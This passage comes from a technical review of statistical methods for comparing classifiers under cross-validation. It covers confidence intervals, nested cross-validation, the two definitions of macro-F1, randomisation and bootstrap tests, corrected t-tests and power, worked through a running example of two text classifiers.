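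Few text classifiers are likely to be that stable when trained on 900 texts. For a fixed number of folds, however, a weaker condition is enough: as the training samples grow, the losses of models trained on different samples must become nearly the same. In logistic regression scored by accuracy, for example, replacing one of n training texts moves the decision boundary by roughly 1/n, so it changes the result for about that share of new texts. Then ns doesn't shrink as n grows, and the stronger condition fails. The weaker one can still hold because the boundary approaches a fixed position.

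The interval that follows from the theorem is practically the usual one, because one of the two variance estimates that Bayle and colleagues prove valid is the variance of all n losses around their mean. In their experiments on particle physics and flight delays, their intervals were narrower than those from popular alternatives. But the intervals are valid for the average error of those K models, and another dataset would give different models with a different average error.

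A researcher comparing learning algorithms usually wants the expected error over all possible training sets. Austern and Zhou (2020), in *Asymptotics of Cross-Validation*, proved central limit theorems for both targets under stricter stability conditions. These conditions limit both the effect of replacing one training example and how much that effect changes when a second example is replaced. For the expected error, the variance has the same three parts as in O'Connell and Speiser's formula, but the usual interval includes only the variation from test cases.

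Where the other two parts are negligible, the usual interval works for both targets. For other cases, Austern and Zhou suggest estimating the full variance by splitting the data into halves, running cross-validation on one half, then replacing one example at a time with one from the other half and rerunning cross-validation after each swap. The sum of the squared changes in the score estimates the variance. With 1,000 texts and ten folds, this takes about 5,000 training runs. Austern and Zhou's original formula was missing a factor, which made the intervals about 1.4 times too wide.

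*A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) also treats both targets and uses the theorems to build confidence sets for choosing among several models.

### The average error and the error of the model in hand

After cross-validation, most practitioners train a final model on all the data and report the cross-validated error as that model's error. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation: what does it estimate and how well does it do it?*, proved that for ordinary least squares regression, the cross-validated error gives little information about that particular model's error. It is a better estimate of the average error of models trained on other datasets from the same source.

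Their proof assumes a linear model with normal noise. For given input features, the final model's true error depends on the data only through its fitted coefficients, while the cross-validated error depends only on the residuals, the gaps between observed and fitted outcomes. The coefficients and residuals are statistically independent, so the cross-validated error is no more likely to be high when the final model is unusually bad. Running cross-validation on a second dataset with the same features and freshly drawn outcomes would reveal just as much about the first model.

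The two targets differ noticeably only when there are many features relative to the amount of data, and the difference becomes negligible as the dataset grows with the number of features fixed. Bates and colleagues also simulated logistic regression, where the cross-validated error weakly followed the model's own error.

They also simulated 90 examples with 1,000 features, four of which affected the outcome, and fitted a logistic regression that sets most coefficients to zero. The usual interval should have missed the true error 10% of the time, but it missed 31% of the time. The estimated variance was too small by a factor of 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times wider.

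### Nested cross-validation

To get better intervals, Bates and colleagues measure directly how far a cross-validated estimate tends to be from the truth. They hold out a fold, run cross-validation on the rest, and compare the result with the error on the held-out fold. The squared gap between the two is on average

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\bar e_{\text{in}}-\bar e_{\text{out}})^2\right]=\text{MSE}+\mathbb{E}\left[(\bar e_{\text{out}}-\text{Err})^2\right]$$

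MSE is the mean squared error of the inner estimate, and Err is the true error of the model trained on all the data outside the held-out fold. The last term is the noise from testing that model on a finite number of examples. It is easy to estimate because no held-out example influenced the model. Subtracting it leaves the MSE.

For the 1,000 texts and ten folds, the procedure is:

1. Set aside one fold of 100 texts.
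2. Run nine-fold cross-validation on the other 900, training on 800 and testing on 100 each time. Average the 900 losses to get $\bar e_{\text{in}}$.
3. Train on all 900 texts, test on the 100 set aside, and average the losses to get $\bar e_{\text{out}}$.
4. Record the squared gap $(\bar e_{\text{in}}-\bar e_{\text{out}})^2$, and the variance of the 100 held-out losses divided by 100.
5. Repeat with each of the ten folds set aside, and then with many new random partitions.
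6. Subtract the average of the second quantity from the average of the first. Multiply by 9/10, because the estimate applies to 900 texts and not 1,000.
7. Take the square root as the standard error. If it is smaller than the usual standard error, or more than √10 times as large, replace it with the nearer of these limits.
8. Centre the interval on the average of the inner losses, corrected for the smaller training sets.

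Suppose A's error rate is 19%, so the held-out noise averages 0.00154, and suppose the squared gap averages 0.00180. The difference is 0.00026, which gives a standard error of 0.0153 after rescaling, compared with the usual 0.0124. Because this difference is small relative to the two numbers being subtracted, it takes many partitions to estimate precisely. Bates and colleagues used 200, which would mean 20,000 training runs here.

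This doesn't conflict with the proof that one run of cross-validation cannot give an unbiased variance estimate, because the procedure trains additional models on smaller subsets. In simulations with a target of 10%, the intervals missed the error of the final model this often:

| Simulated classification task | Usual interval | Nested interval | Width of nested interval relative to usual |
|---|---|---|---|
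| 100 examples, 20 features, lowest possible error 33% | 18% | 8% | 1.23 |
| 100 examples, 20 features, lowest possible error 23% | 14% | 5% | 1.47 |
| 200 examples, 1,000 features | 21% | 8% | 1.66 |
| 90 examples, 1,000 correlated features | 30% | 13% | 1.80 |

Classifiers that count words often have more features than training texts, so the last two rows are probably the better guide for them. Bates and colleagues proved that the MSE estimate is unbiased for the slightly smaller dataset, but their evidence for the coverage comes from simulations. They tested only the errors of single methods, though the same steps would work on differences in loss between two methods.

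### Thirteen methods on nineteen problems

In *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024) compared 13 ways of building intervals on 19 regression and classification problems. They needed to know the true errors, so they used one very large physics dataset and generated 18 others, some by imitating real data. They usually drew 500 datasets for each combination of problem, algorithm and dataset size, with sizes from 100 to 10,000 examples, and measured each model's true error on another 100,000 examples. They first tested the methods with linear models, decision trees and random forests, then tested the best ones with neural networks and boosted trees.

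They dropped methods whose coverage was on average more than ten percentage points below 95%, or whose intervals were typically about twice as wide as necessary. Of the methods that passed, they set aside one because it needed too much computation and the 5×2 method because of its poor coverage, which left five. For random forests, the 5×2 method's coverage fell as datasets grew, because the intervals became narrower but stayed centred on the error of a model trained on only half the data.

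| Method | Coverage of 95% intervals | Main drawback | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected resampled t-interval, 25 random 90/10 splits | Close to 95% | Slightly less accurate than conservative-Z | 25 |
| Conservative-Z, Nadeau and Bengio's split-half method | Close to 95% | Wider intervals | 105 to 510 |
| Nested cross-validation, five folds, 25 repetitions | Close to 95% on small datasets | Unreliable with few repetitions | 625 |
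| Usual interval from single examples | Too low, especially for decision trees | Leaves out variation from training data | 5 or 10 |
| Single 90/10 split | About 4 points too low | Much wider intervals | 1 |

The usual interval kept its coverage of the average error of the K models, the target Bayle and colleagues had defined. For algorithms that were still improving with more data, its coverage of the error of a model trained on all the data fell as datasets grew. For decision trees, coverage also fell as the number of folds rose, even though the 2020 theory is meant to apply to them. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues suggest that untuned trees may be too sensitive to single examples.

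They recommend nested cross-validation or conservative-Z for datasets of up to about 100 examples, and the corrected t-interval or conservative-Z for larger ones. Nested cross-validation did badly on neural networks with only three repetitions, where almost all its standard errors came from the limits in step 7 rather than the MSE estimate.

Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues' averages exclude three regression problems with extreme outliers or highly correlated features, on which every method did very poorly under squared error. They didn't test macro-F1 or any task with more than two classes. They note that the corrected t-interval and conservative-Z could be used with F1 scores, but nested cross-validation could not, because it needs a loss for each example. All the intervals were for the error of one method, not for the difference between two. Most of the variation in a single error rate usually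 comes from which texts are in the test set, and the corrected interval measures this well. Comparing two methods on the same texts removes much of that variation, so training variation, which the correction mostly misses, can become a larger share of what is left.

### Coverage on two thousand real datasets

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured coverage on up to 1,850 real datasets per algorithm, taken from public repositories. He set aside half of each dataset, ran five-fold cross-validation on the other half, and checked whether the interval contained the area under the ROC curve (AUC) on the half set aside. The interval's half-width was 1.96 times the standard deviation of the five fold AUCs, divided by √5. Coverage averaged 55% over logistic regression, random forests and decision trees. Replacing 1.96 with the larger value from the t distribution raised this to 70%.

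The dependence between folds explains only part of this shortfall. The multiplier 1.96 is too small for a standard deviation estimated from five numbers, and would give 88% coverage even if the folds were independent. Roth also treated the score on the held-out half as the true value, but that half is no larger than the one used for cross-validation, and its score is about as uncertain. With both problems, independent folds would have given about 76% coverage. The observed 55% is still far lower, but such an interval would miss the algorithm's true performance less often than that figure suggests.

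Roth then compared six kinds of interval on logistic regression and decision trees. The best, which he calls "Conservative-Z", had 87% coverage. It uses the standard deviation of the fold scores without dividing by √5, so it is 2.24 times as wide as the naive interval. It is unrelated to Nadeau and Bengio's method of the same name.

Roth recommends this wide interval, but its width is arbitrary because it depends on the number of folds. More folds mean smaller test sets, so the fold scores vary more and the interval widens. For the ten-fold macro-F1 comparison of A and B, the interval would run from −0.058 to 0.098, and repeating the cross-validation would not narrow it.

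The corrected resampled t-interval had only 76% coverage in the same comparison. This seems to contradict Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues, but it is weak evidence against the interval, because the code may have computed one interval twice. Roth reports exactly the same coverage for another interval that uses the same variance estimate but a different critical value, and the two should have different widths. Also, for a single run of five folds, a corrected interval with the proper t value extends 1.86 standard deviations either side of the mean, nearly the same as the 1.96 of the interval with 87% coverage. Roth's bootstrap interval had a more obvious problem, with 22% coverage for decision trees.

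### Two stable algorithms, one unstable comparison

The condition in the 2020 theorem compares an algorithm's instability with the variance $\sigma_V^2$. For the error of one method, that variance stays well above zero because some texts are always harder than others. For the difference between two similar methods, it can approach zero, because methods that learn nearly the same rule have similar losses on each text, and these cancel. The condition then requires the instability of the difference to shrink even faster, which it may not do.

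Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2026), in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, proved that this happens with the Lasso and with soft-thresholding. The Lasso is a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many to exactly zero. Soft-thresholding fits an ordinary regression, then moves every coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount, setting any smaller than that amount to zero. They compared each algorithm with itself at a slightly different penalty and measured relative instability by the ratio $r=ns/\sigma_V^2$, where n is now the size of the training set. This ratio must approach zero for the theorem to apply. It does for either algorithm alone, but for the comparison it grows at least as fast as √n.

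A rough calculation for soft-thresholding shows why. The two versions differ by about 1/n in each coefficient that both keep, and not at all in a coefficient that both set to zero. If the true coefficient is zero, its estimate varies by about 1/√n from sample to sample, and replacing one training example moves it by about 1/n. The replacement therefore has a chance of about 1/√n of pushing the estimate across the cutoff, which changes the difference between the versions by about 1/n. The average squared change is then about 1/n² × 1/√n. The variance $\sigma_V^2$ is about 1/n², so multiplying the average squared change by n and dividing by $\sigma_V^2$ gives about √n.

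The proof assumes a true linear model with independent normal features and normal noise, which are ideal conditions for regression. This makes the negative result stronger, because the failure doesn't depend on badly behaved data. The result does require at least one feature with a true coefficient of zero.

In the simulations, the data had ten features, six of them irrelevant, and between 100 and 100,000 examples split into ten folds. For a single algorithm, the standardised error of the cross-validated score approached the normal distribution that the theorem predicts. When two algorithms were compared, the standardised error of the difference in their scores also looked normal, but its spread was too large, and the confidence intervals covered the true difference far too rarely. More data did not fix this. The result was the same when the Lasso's penalty was chosen by an inner cross-validation,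 as researchers normally do.

In simulations, two versions of ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without setting any to zero, met the stability condition, and so did soft-thresholding when every feature mattered. Bayle, Janson and Mackey make no claim about other algorithms and leave open whether relative instability always makes the interval invalid. They advise checking a comparison's stability before using such an interval, but know of no broad conditions that are easy to check.

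The problem is most likely when the methods are nearly identical, such as two settings of one classifier or a model with and without a minor component. The variance of the difference stays substantial if A and B disagree on 180 of the 1,000 texts, but small changes caused by the training data matter much more if they disagree on only ten.

Bayle, Janson and Mackey also give a safer interval that needs only a valid interval for each method. The researcher computes a 97.5% interval for each error rate, then subtracts A's upper end from B's lower end, and A's lower end from B's upper end. A's error rate of 19% has an interval from 16.2% to 21.8%, and B's 23% has one from 20.0% to 26.0%, so the interval for A's advantage runs from −1.8 to 9.8 percentage points. This interval includes zero, while the paired interval, from 1.4 to 6.6 points, did not. The safer interval is more than twice as wide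 because it ignores that both methods tend to make errors on the same texts.

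## What does a small difference in macro-F1 mean?

Macro-F1 is calculated over a set of texts rather than for each one, and a rare class can account for most of its uncertainty. A's gain of 0.020 over B could come from three texts or from forty, and it's impossible to tell which from the score alone.

### Precision, recall and F1

For any one class, a classifier's predictions give three counts. True positives (TP) are texts of the class that the classifier recognises. False positives (FP) are texts of other classes that it puts there by mistake, and false negatives (FN) are texts of the class that it misses. Precision P is the share of its predictions for the class that are right, and recall R is the share of the class that it finds:

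$$P=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad R=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so high precision can't make up for very poor recall.

Suppose method B makes these predictions for the 1,000 texts, collected from the ten test folds of one cross-validation run:

| True class | Predicted common | Predicted middle | Predicted rare | F1 |
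|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common (700) | 590 | 106 | 4 | 0.848 |
| Middle (260) | 94 | 160 | 6 | 0.595 |
| Rare (40) | 8 | 12 | 20 | 0.571 |

B finds 20 of the 40 rare texts, misses the other 20 and wrongly labels 10 texts from other classes as rare, so its F1 for the rare class is 40/(40 + 10 + 20) = 0.571. Its macro-F1, the mean of the three class scores, is 0.671, and its accuracy is 77%.

### Two formulas with the same name

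Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, pointed out that researchers use the name for two different calculations. With C classes, and with $\bar P$ and $\bar R$ for the average precision and recall over classes, they are

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}F_{1,c}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{2\bar P\bar R}{\bar P+\bar R}$$

Macro-F1 has two formulas. The first averages the F1 scores of the classes, as scikit-learn does. The second averages precision and recall across the classes, then computes F1 from those averages. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) defines macro-F1 by the second formula, and *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) lists published evaluations that used it.

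The two can rank classifiers differently. For example, another version of B might predict the rare class for only 12 texts, all correctly. It would assign the ten texts that B wrongly called rare to their correct classes, but it would miss eight rare texts that B found, assigning four to each of the other classes.

| | Rare-class precision | Rare-class recall | Mean of class F1 scores | F1 of mean precision and recall |
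|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.671 | 0.675 |
| Cautious version | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.639 | 0.686 |

B scores 0.033 higher on the first formula and 0.011 lower on the second. The second formula multiplies the precision of each class by the recall of every other class, so perfect precision on rare texts partly offsets poor recall on them.

Opitz and Burst proved that the second formula never gives a lower score than the first, and that the two scores are equal only when precision equals recall in every class. The gap can approach 0.5. In their simulations with less extreme classifiers on unbalanced data, it reached about two percentage points, as large as A's advantage over B. They recommend the mean of the class F1 scores and ask researchers to at least say which formula they used.

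### What one text is worth

The effect of a single prediction depends on the class it belongs to. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model evaluations, gives the derivatives of F1. With d = 2TP + FP + FN, one more true positive raises F1 by about 2(1 − F1)/d, and one more false positive or false negative lowers it by about F1/d. Correctly classifying a text that the model had missed adds a true positive and removes a false negative. In whole numbers, the class F1 then rises by exactly

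$$\frac{2-F_1}{d+1}$$

A test fold holds four texts from the rare class. If a model finds two of them, misses two and makes one false positive, its rare-class F1 in that fold is 4/7, or 0.571. Finding one more text raises it to 6/8, or 0.750. This increase of 0.179 adds 0.06 to the fold's macro-F1, three times A's advantage. The correction also removes a false positive from the class the model had wrongly chosen, which adds another 0.002 to 0.004.

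Over all 1,000 texts, d is 70 instead of 7. Each additional rare text that B classifies correctly raises the rare class's F1 by 0.020 and macro-F1 by 0.007, of which less than 0.001 comes from the other class. Three more therefore raise macro-F1 by 0.020. B would need to correct about 30 common texts that it had labeled middle to get the same gain.

The last row of the next table shows a third route, in which A makes 40 fewer errors than B but does slightly worse on the rare class.

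| | Common texts right | Middle texts right | Rare texts right | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 590 | 160 | 20 | 77.0% | 0.671 |
| B with three more rare texts right | 590 | 160 | 23 | 77.3% | 0.691 |
| A with 40 fewer errors | 616 | 176 | 18 | 81.0% | 0.691 |

Macro-F1 alone doesn't distinguish the last two rows, even though the rare-class F1 rises to 0.630 in one and falls to 0.529 in the other.

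The same gain in macro-F1 means more on a larger or better balanced dataset. In *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026) classified 900 Reddit comments by whether they spread, corrected or ignored a false claim, with 300 comments in each class. Their fine-tuned model scored a macro-F1 of 0.62, and the best language model without task-specific training scored 0.50. Because the classes are the same size, each correctly classified comment adds about 1/900 to macro-F1, so the gap of 0.12 represents about a hundred comments.

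### Averaging folds or pooling predictions

Averaging accuracy over equal-sized folds gives the same result as computing it over all the predictions at once, because each text contributes the same amount. A text's contribution to F1 depends on the predictions for the other texts in the test set. Suppose a fold contains four texts from a rare class. If a classifier finds none of them and has one false positive, correctly labeling one more raises the class F1 from 0 to 0.33. If it finds three and has no false positives, correctly labeling the fourth raises the class F1 from 0.86 to 1.

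Forman and Scholz (2010), in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, showed that an F1 score can depend on how the results from the folds are combined. They ran stratified four-fold cross-validation of one text classifier on 1,504 documents, 15 of them in the class of interest. The F1 scores on the four folds were 100%, 89%, 38% and 50%. From the same predictions, averaging these scores gave 69%, computing F1 from the average precision and recall gave 73%, and computing it from the total counts over all four folds gave 58%.

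Forman and Scholz simulated ten-fold cross-validation on 1,000 cases a million times, using a classifier with a fixed true F1, to find out which figure is closest to the truth. F1 from the pooled counts was almost unbiased, and they recommend it. The average of fold scores was usually too low when the class was rare. It also favoured methods that err towards false positives, because a method scores zero in any fold where it makes no predictions for the class.

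A calculation for the rare class shows the size of this effect. *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis* (2026) models the true positives and false positives as independent binomial counts, with the number of positive cases fixed. Under this model, consider two methods with the same pooled F1:

- One finds half the rare texts and makes an average of one false positive per fold. Its pooled F1 is 0.571, but its fold scores average 0.55.
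- The other finds 80% of the rare texts and makes four false positives per fold. Its pooled F1 is also 0.571, but its fold scores average 0.58.

The difference of 0.03 in the rare class accounts for 0.01 in macro-F1, which is half of A's advantage, even though the two methods are equal by the pooled measure. More repetitions would estimate this gap more precisely but would not reduce it.

A test on fold scores concerns the average of those scores. When a researcher reports pooled macro-F1 beside a fold-level p-value, the p-value applies to a different quantity from the reported macro-F1.

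### Folds without rare texts

When a fold has no texts of a class and the model predicts none, F1 for that class is 0/0, which software handles in different ways. By default, scikit-learn leaves the class out and averages the others. If the rare class were left out and B had its usual scores on the common and middle classes, the fold's macro-F1 would be 0.72. If B mislabeled one text in that fold as rare, the rare class would be included with an F1 of zero, and macro-F1 would drop to about 0.48.

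Splitting the 1,000 texts into ten folds without regard to class leaves at least one fold with no text from the rare class about 13% of the time. Over ten repetitions, the chance that this happens at least once is about 75%.

Stratification prevents this by putting four rare texts in every fold, but the model may still miss all four. A model that finds each rare text with probability one half misses all four in one fold out of 16 on average, so nearly half of all ten-fold runs contain a fold with a rare-class F1 of zero. Forman and Scholz also give an example of this, in which a classifier labelled nothing as positive in one of four folds. The average F1 was 67% with that fold scored as zero and 89% with it left out. Pooling the folds gave 77%.

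Baygin and colleagues also say that stratification in general keeps class counts more stable but cannot make up for a test set that is too small. Balancing every class across folds is also usually impossible when each text can have several labels.

### Swapping the two models' predictions

McNemar's test works on accuracy and ignores how much each class counts. A randomisation test works for any score. If two models are interchangeable, it shouldn't matter which of them made which prediction, so the researcher can swap them at random and see how large a difference arises by chance:

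1. Compute macro-F1 for both models on the same texts, and record the difference.
2. For each text, swap the two models' predictions with probability one half.
3. Recompute both scores and the difference.
4. Repeat many times. The p-value is (c + 1)/(N + 1), where N is the number of repetitions and c is the number that gave a difference at least as large as the real one.

*More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences* (Yeh, 2000) uses a version of this test to compare two methods for finding grammatical relations in text. The first had an F1 of 47.5% and the second 35.2%. In 14,794 of 1,048,576 random shuffles, the first method's lead was at least as large as in the real data, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.014.

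Yeh was mainly concerned that common tests miss real differences because, like the test for two proportions, they treat the two methods' results as unrelated. Across ten comparisons of two different methods, the median correlation between their results was 0.38, which makes the assumed standard deviation of the difference 27% too large. A test that swaps the two methods' predictions avoids this problem.

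When A and B differ on only a few texts, the test is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose they make identical predictions except on three rare texts, which A gets right and B gets wrong. There are 2³ = 8 ways to swap or keep these predictions, and only two give a difference as large as 0.020 in either direction, so the two-sided p-value is 2/8, or 0.25. To reach significance at the 5% level, A would need at least six such texts and no losses. Six would give a p-value of 2/64, or 0.03.

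Suppose A makes 40 fewer errors than B, with 110 texts that only A gets right and 70 that only B gets right. Ten of these 180 texts are from rare classes, four in A's favour and six in B's. McNemar's test on accuracy gives p = 0.004. A randomisation test on macro-F1 swaps the two systems' predictions at random, and a swap on a rare-class text changes macro-F1 far more than a swap on a common one. By a rough calculation, the randomised differences in macro-F1 have a standard deviation of about 0.025, mostly because of the ten rare-class texts, so the observed gain of 0.020 has a p-value of about 0.4. The same predictions therefore give strong evidence that A is more accurate but weak evidence that it has a better macro-F1.

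### Resampling the texts

The paired bootstrap estimates how much the difference in macro-F1 would vary from one test set to another. The researcher draws 1,000 texts with replacement from the 1,000 test texts, uses the same draw for both models, and recomputes the difference. After repeating this several thousand times, the researcher takes the range of the middle 95% of the differences as a 95% confidence interval.

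Several recent papers use this test on macro-F1. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2026) proposes a way to give a language model extra information about classes it tends to confuse. The method's gains over the second-best method ranged from 0.3 to 2.7 percentage points in six comparisons, and three of the gains were not significant. On a set of legal texts, the gain was 1.2 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 2.2 and p = 0.016.

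The point estimates in this test came from a separate run of the same model. Because the model's output is not deterministic, they differed from the paper's main results by up to 1.8 points, which is larger than most of the gains. The bootstrap resamples the texts but keeps each model's predictions fixed, so its interval does not include this variation.

A rare class can make the interval around a difference in macro-F1 very wide. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier and compares it with an earlier one, Sójka. On micro-F1, which pools the counts of all classes before computing F1, Baszta led by 0.026, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.049. On macro-F1 over five categories, it trailed by 0.070, with an interval from −0.263 to 0.046, which is nearly seven times as wide. Micro-F1 was more precise but not very informative, because a rule that always gave the same answer scored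 0.910 on it, against 0.929 for Baszta. The same rule scored 0.197 on macro-F1.

The bootstrap can also be too confident when a difference depends on few texts. In the earlier case, A and B differ only on three rare texts, all in A's favour. No resample can put B ahead, and a resample shows no difference only if it contains none of the three texts, which happens about 5% of the time. *HydroJEV* (2026), a study of attacks and faults in water networks, uses the share of resamples with a difference of zero or less as a one-sided p-value, and doubles the smaller tail in some two-sided tests. Here that gives 0.05 one-sided and 0.10 two-sided, while the randomisation test gives 0.25 two-sided. With four such texts, the two-sided p-values are 0.04 for the bootstrap and 0.125 for the randomisation test, so the difference is significant only under the bootstrap.

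*HydroJEV* also resamples within each class, so every resample has the same class sizes as the test set. With ordinary resampling, the number of rare texts among 1,000 would usually fall between 28 and 52. Fixing it at 40 is appropriate if the researcher chose the class sizes, but if they arose by chance, it leaves out a source of variation.

### Intervals for macro-F1 and their coverage

Formulas also exist for the standard error of a single macro-F1 score. Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues derived one in *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores* (2021) using the delta method, which approximates a complicated function by a straight line near the observed value. They assume that the counts in the table of predictions come from independent examples.

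For B's predictions, their formula gives a standard error of 0.027 and a 95% interval from 0.619 to 0.724. About 78% of the variance comes from the rare class, which makes up 4% of the texts. The interval is five times as wide as A's advantage, but the difference could still be real, because the interval describes B's score alone and two methods tested on the same texts share much of their variation.

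Takahashi and colleagues checked the coverage of their intervals with a million simulated datasets for each setting. In their unbalanced example, one class had 80% of the cases, the other two had 10% each, and the classifier did poorly on the small ones. The 95% intervals contained the true macro-F1 this often:

| Number of examples | Coverage with equal classes | Coverage with classes of 80%, 10% and 10% |
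|---|---|---|
| 25 | 90% | 79% |
| 50 | 94% | 86% |
| 100 | 94% | 91% |
| 500 | 95% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 95% |

At 100 examples, each small class in this simulation had ten cases. A single fold of the 1,000 texts has only four rare texts, so an interval from one fold would probably be less reliable. The full dataset has 40 rare texts, as many as each small class has in a simulated sample of 400, where the formula should work reasonably well.

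André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, found a similar pattern for bootstrap intervals. They fitted distributions to the outputs of 19 trained models on each of 12 image classification tasks, drew thousands of test sets from each distribution, and counted how often the intervals contained the true score. Macro-averaged scores needed more data than micro-averaged ones. Accuracy reached 94% coverage with about 50 cases, but balanced accuracy, which averages recall over classes, needed about three times as many. The worst coverage failures usually occurred on unbalanced test sets. The percentile bootstrap described above was the most reliable version across settings, although a bias-corrected version did better for F1 on small samples.

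*Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score* (Lam, Gopal and Qian, 2023) proposes two intervals for F1 in a single class, both based on Wilson's method for proportions. In the paper's experiments, both had better coverage and length than the two methods already in use.

All of these methods assume independent examples. Takahashi and colleagues applied their formula to a study of sleep stages and got an interval from 0.801 to 0.809 for the best classifier's macro-F1. The data were about 59,000 half-minute recordings, but they came from only 62 people, and recordings of one person resemble each other. Baygin and colleagues give a formula for the effective sample size in such cases:

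$$N_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{N}{1+(\bar m-1)r}$$

Here $\bar m$ is the number of recordings per person and r is the correlation between recordings of the same person. In their example, 600 recordings from 30 people with r = 0.6 carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. Text datasets have the same problem if one author wrote many of the texts. The remedy is to resample or swap whole authors instead of single texts, and to keep each author's texts in one fold.

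### What these tests measure after cross-validation

On a separate test set, the randomisation test, the paired bootstrap and Takahashi's formula have the same limitation as McNemar's test. They measure the noise from testing a trained model on a limited number of examples, which Eve and colleagues call evaluation noise, but not the variation between training sets. They are therefore better suited to choosing between two trained models than to comparing learning algorithms.

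Some researchers instead apply these tests to predictions pooled across cross-validation folds. Lee and colleagues ran permutation tests on all 900 predictions from their five folds. *Diffusion-augmented contrastive learning for diabetic retinopathy severity classification* (2026) uses a paired bootstrap of pooled predictions for macro-F1, because a Wilcoxon test on five folds has very little power.

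Pooling solves the power problem, and for macro-F1 it gives the less biased estimate. But tests on pooled macro-F1 treat texts from the same fold as independent, as did the single-example tests that produced so many false positives for Zeng and colleagues, so they probably produce too many as well. This matters little for a gap of 0.12, as in Lee and colleagues' main comparison, but it could easily decide whether a gain of 0.020 is significant.

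### The corrected t-test on fold scores

The corrected resampled t-test, which gave p = 0.15 for A and B after ten runs, needs only one macro-F1 difference per fold, so it works without a score for each text.

The assumption that a fold score is an average over texts is false for macro-F1, but the error this causes can be small. In the binomial model above, for the method that finds half the rare texts, the rare-class F1 of a single fold has about 11 times the variance of the pooled F1, compared with 10 times if F1 were an average over texts. This raises the standard error by only about 6%. A larger problem is that averaging over folds biases F1 by different amounts for methods with different precision and recall, and no standard error includes this bias.

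The fold differences are also far from normally distributed. Finding or missing one rare text changes a fold's macro-F1 by about 0.06, which is more than the standard deviation of the fold differences (0.040). A few folds in which A finds one more rare text than B can therefore account for the whole mean difference.

Published p-values from a single cross-validation run are easy to correct because the correction depends only on the number of folds. The correction divides the t-statistic by 1.5 for five folds and by 1.45 for ten. An uncorrected p-value of 0.03 from five folds becomes 0.09. For the corrected p-value to stay below 0.05, the uncorrected one must be below about 0.014 with five folds and 0.009 with ten.

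*HGPRGDel* (2026), which predicts useful gene deletions in microbes, applies this correction to macro-F1 scores from five folds on each of three metabolic models. It beat the previous method by 7.1, 14.9 and 18.4 percentage points, and scored higher on every fold. Even so, the lowest p-value its two-sided Wilcoxon test could give with five folds was 0.0625.

Researchers still use naive tests for macro-F1. In *MentalMARBERT*, Almalki, Alharigy and colleagues (2026) used an ordinary paired t-test on fold scores to compare Arabic language models that detect signs of mental disorders in tweets, and reported significant gains in macro-F1. Their t statistics need the same division. Their dataset is much larger, though, with 50,670 tweets in six classes and 3,307 tweets in the smallest. If that class has an F1 near their best overall score of 0.86, one more correctly classified tweet adds about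 0.00003 to macro-F1, and a gain of 0.020 from that class alone would take several hundred tweets. Evaluation noise is then small, and more of the uncertainty probably comes from training, which the corrected test mostly leaves out.

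## How large must a difference be, and does repetition help to detect it?

After ten runs of cross-validation, the corrected t-test gives p = 0.15 for A's gain of 0.020 in macro-F1 over B. The corresponding 95% confidence interval runs from −0.008 to 0.048, so the data are consistent with a small loss, no difference, or a gain more than twice the observed one. The result is therefore not evidence that A and B are equally good.

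A statistically significant difference can be told apart from zero, but it may be too small to matter, in which case it lacks practical significance. In *Time for a Change*, Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2017) compared naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, with a more elaborate relative on a hepatitis dataset. The two accuracies differed by 0.2 percentage points. The corrected test gave p = 0.077 with 15 of the fold differences and p = 0.048 with all 100, although the extra 85 came from the same patients. Few people would switch classifiers for 0.2 points.

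### The smallest gain the test can detect

A gain is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds the standard error multiplied by the critical value of t. For A and B, one run of ten folds gives a corrected standard error of 0.0184 and a critical value of 2.26, so the gain must be at least 0.042. The table lists the corresponding threshold for more runs, the true gain that the test would detect 80% of the time (a common target for power), and the chance of detecting a true gain of 0.020. The power figures assume that the correlation between folds is 0.1, as the corrected test does.

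| Runs of 10-fold cross-validation | Smallest significant gain | True gain detected 80% of the time | Chance of detecting a true gain of 0.020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.042 | 0.058 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.028 | 0.039 | 30% |
| Unlimited | 0.026 | 0.037 | 32% |

Ten runs lower the threshold by a third, but any number of further runs lowers it by at most another 0.002. The threshold cannot fall below 0.026 because of the ratio of test to training data in the corrected formula.

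Adding texts lowers the threshold for significance. If the class proportions stay the same and the variance of the fold differences is inversely proportional to fold size, the threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of texts. With ten runs, an observed gain of 0.020 would become significant at about 1,900 texts. An 80% chance of detecting a true gain of that size would require about 3,900 texts, and the same chance of detecting a true gain of 0.010 would require more than 15,000.

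Low power also distorts the significant results. Suppose the true gain is 0.020 and many researchers each run the comparison on their own 1,000 texts. About 30% of them find a significant gain, and their estimates are all around 0.028 or larger. These estimates average about 0.036, nearly double the true gain, so a reader who sees only the significant results will overestimate A's advantage.

### What repeated splitting improves

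Eve and colleagues recommend splitting repeatedly to make the score more precise, which does not contradict the warnings about repetition. They measure this precision by what they call the sample gain of K splits, which is how many times larger a single test set would have to be to measure performance as precisely as the K splits do.

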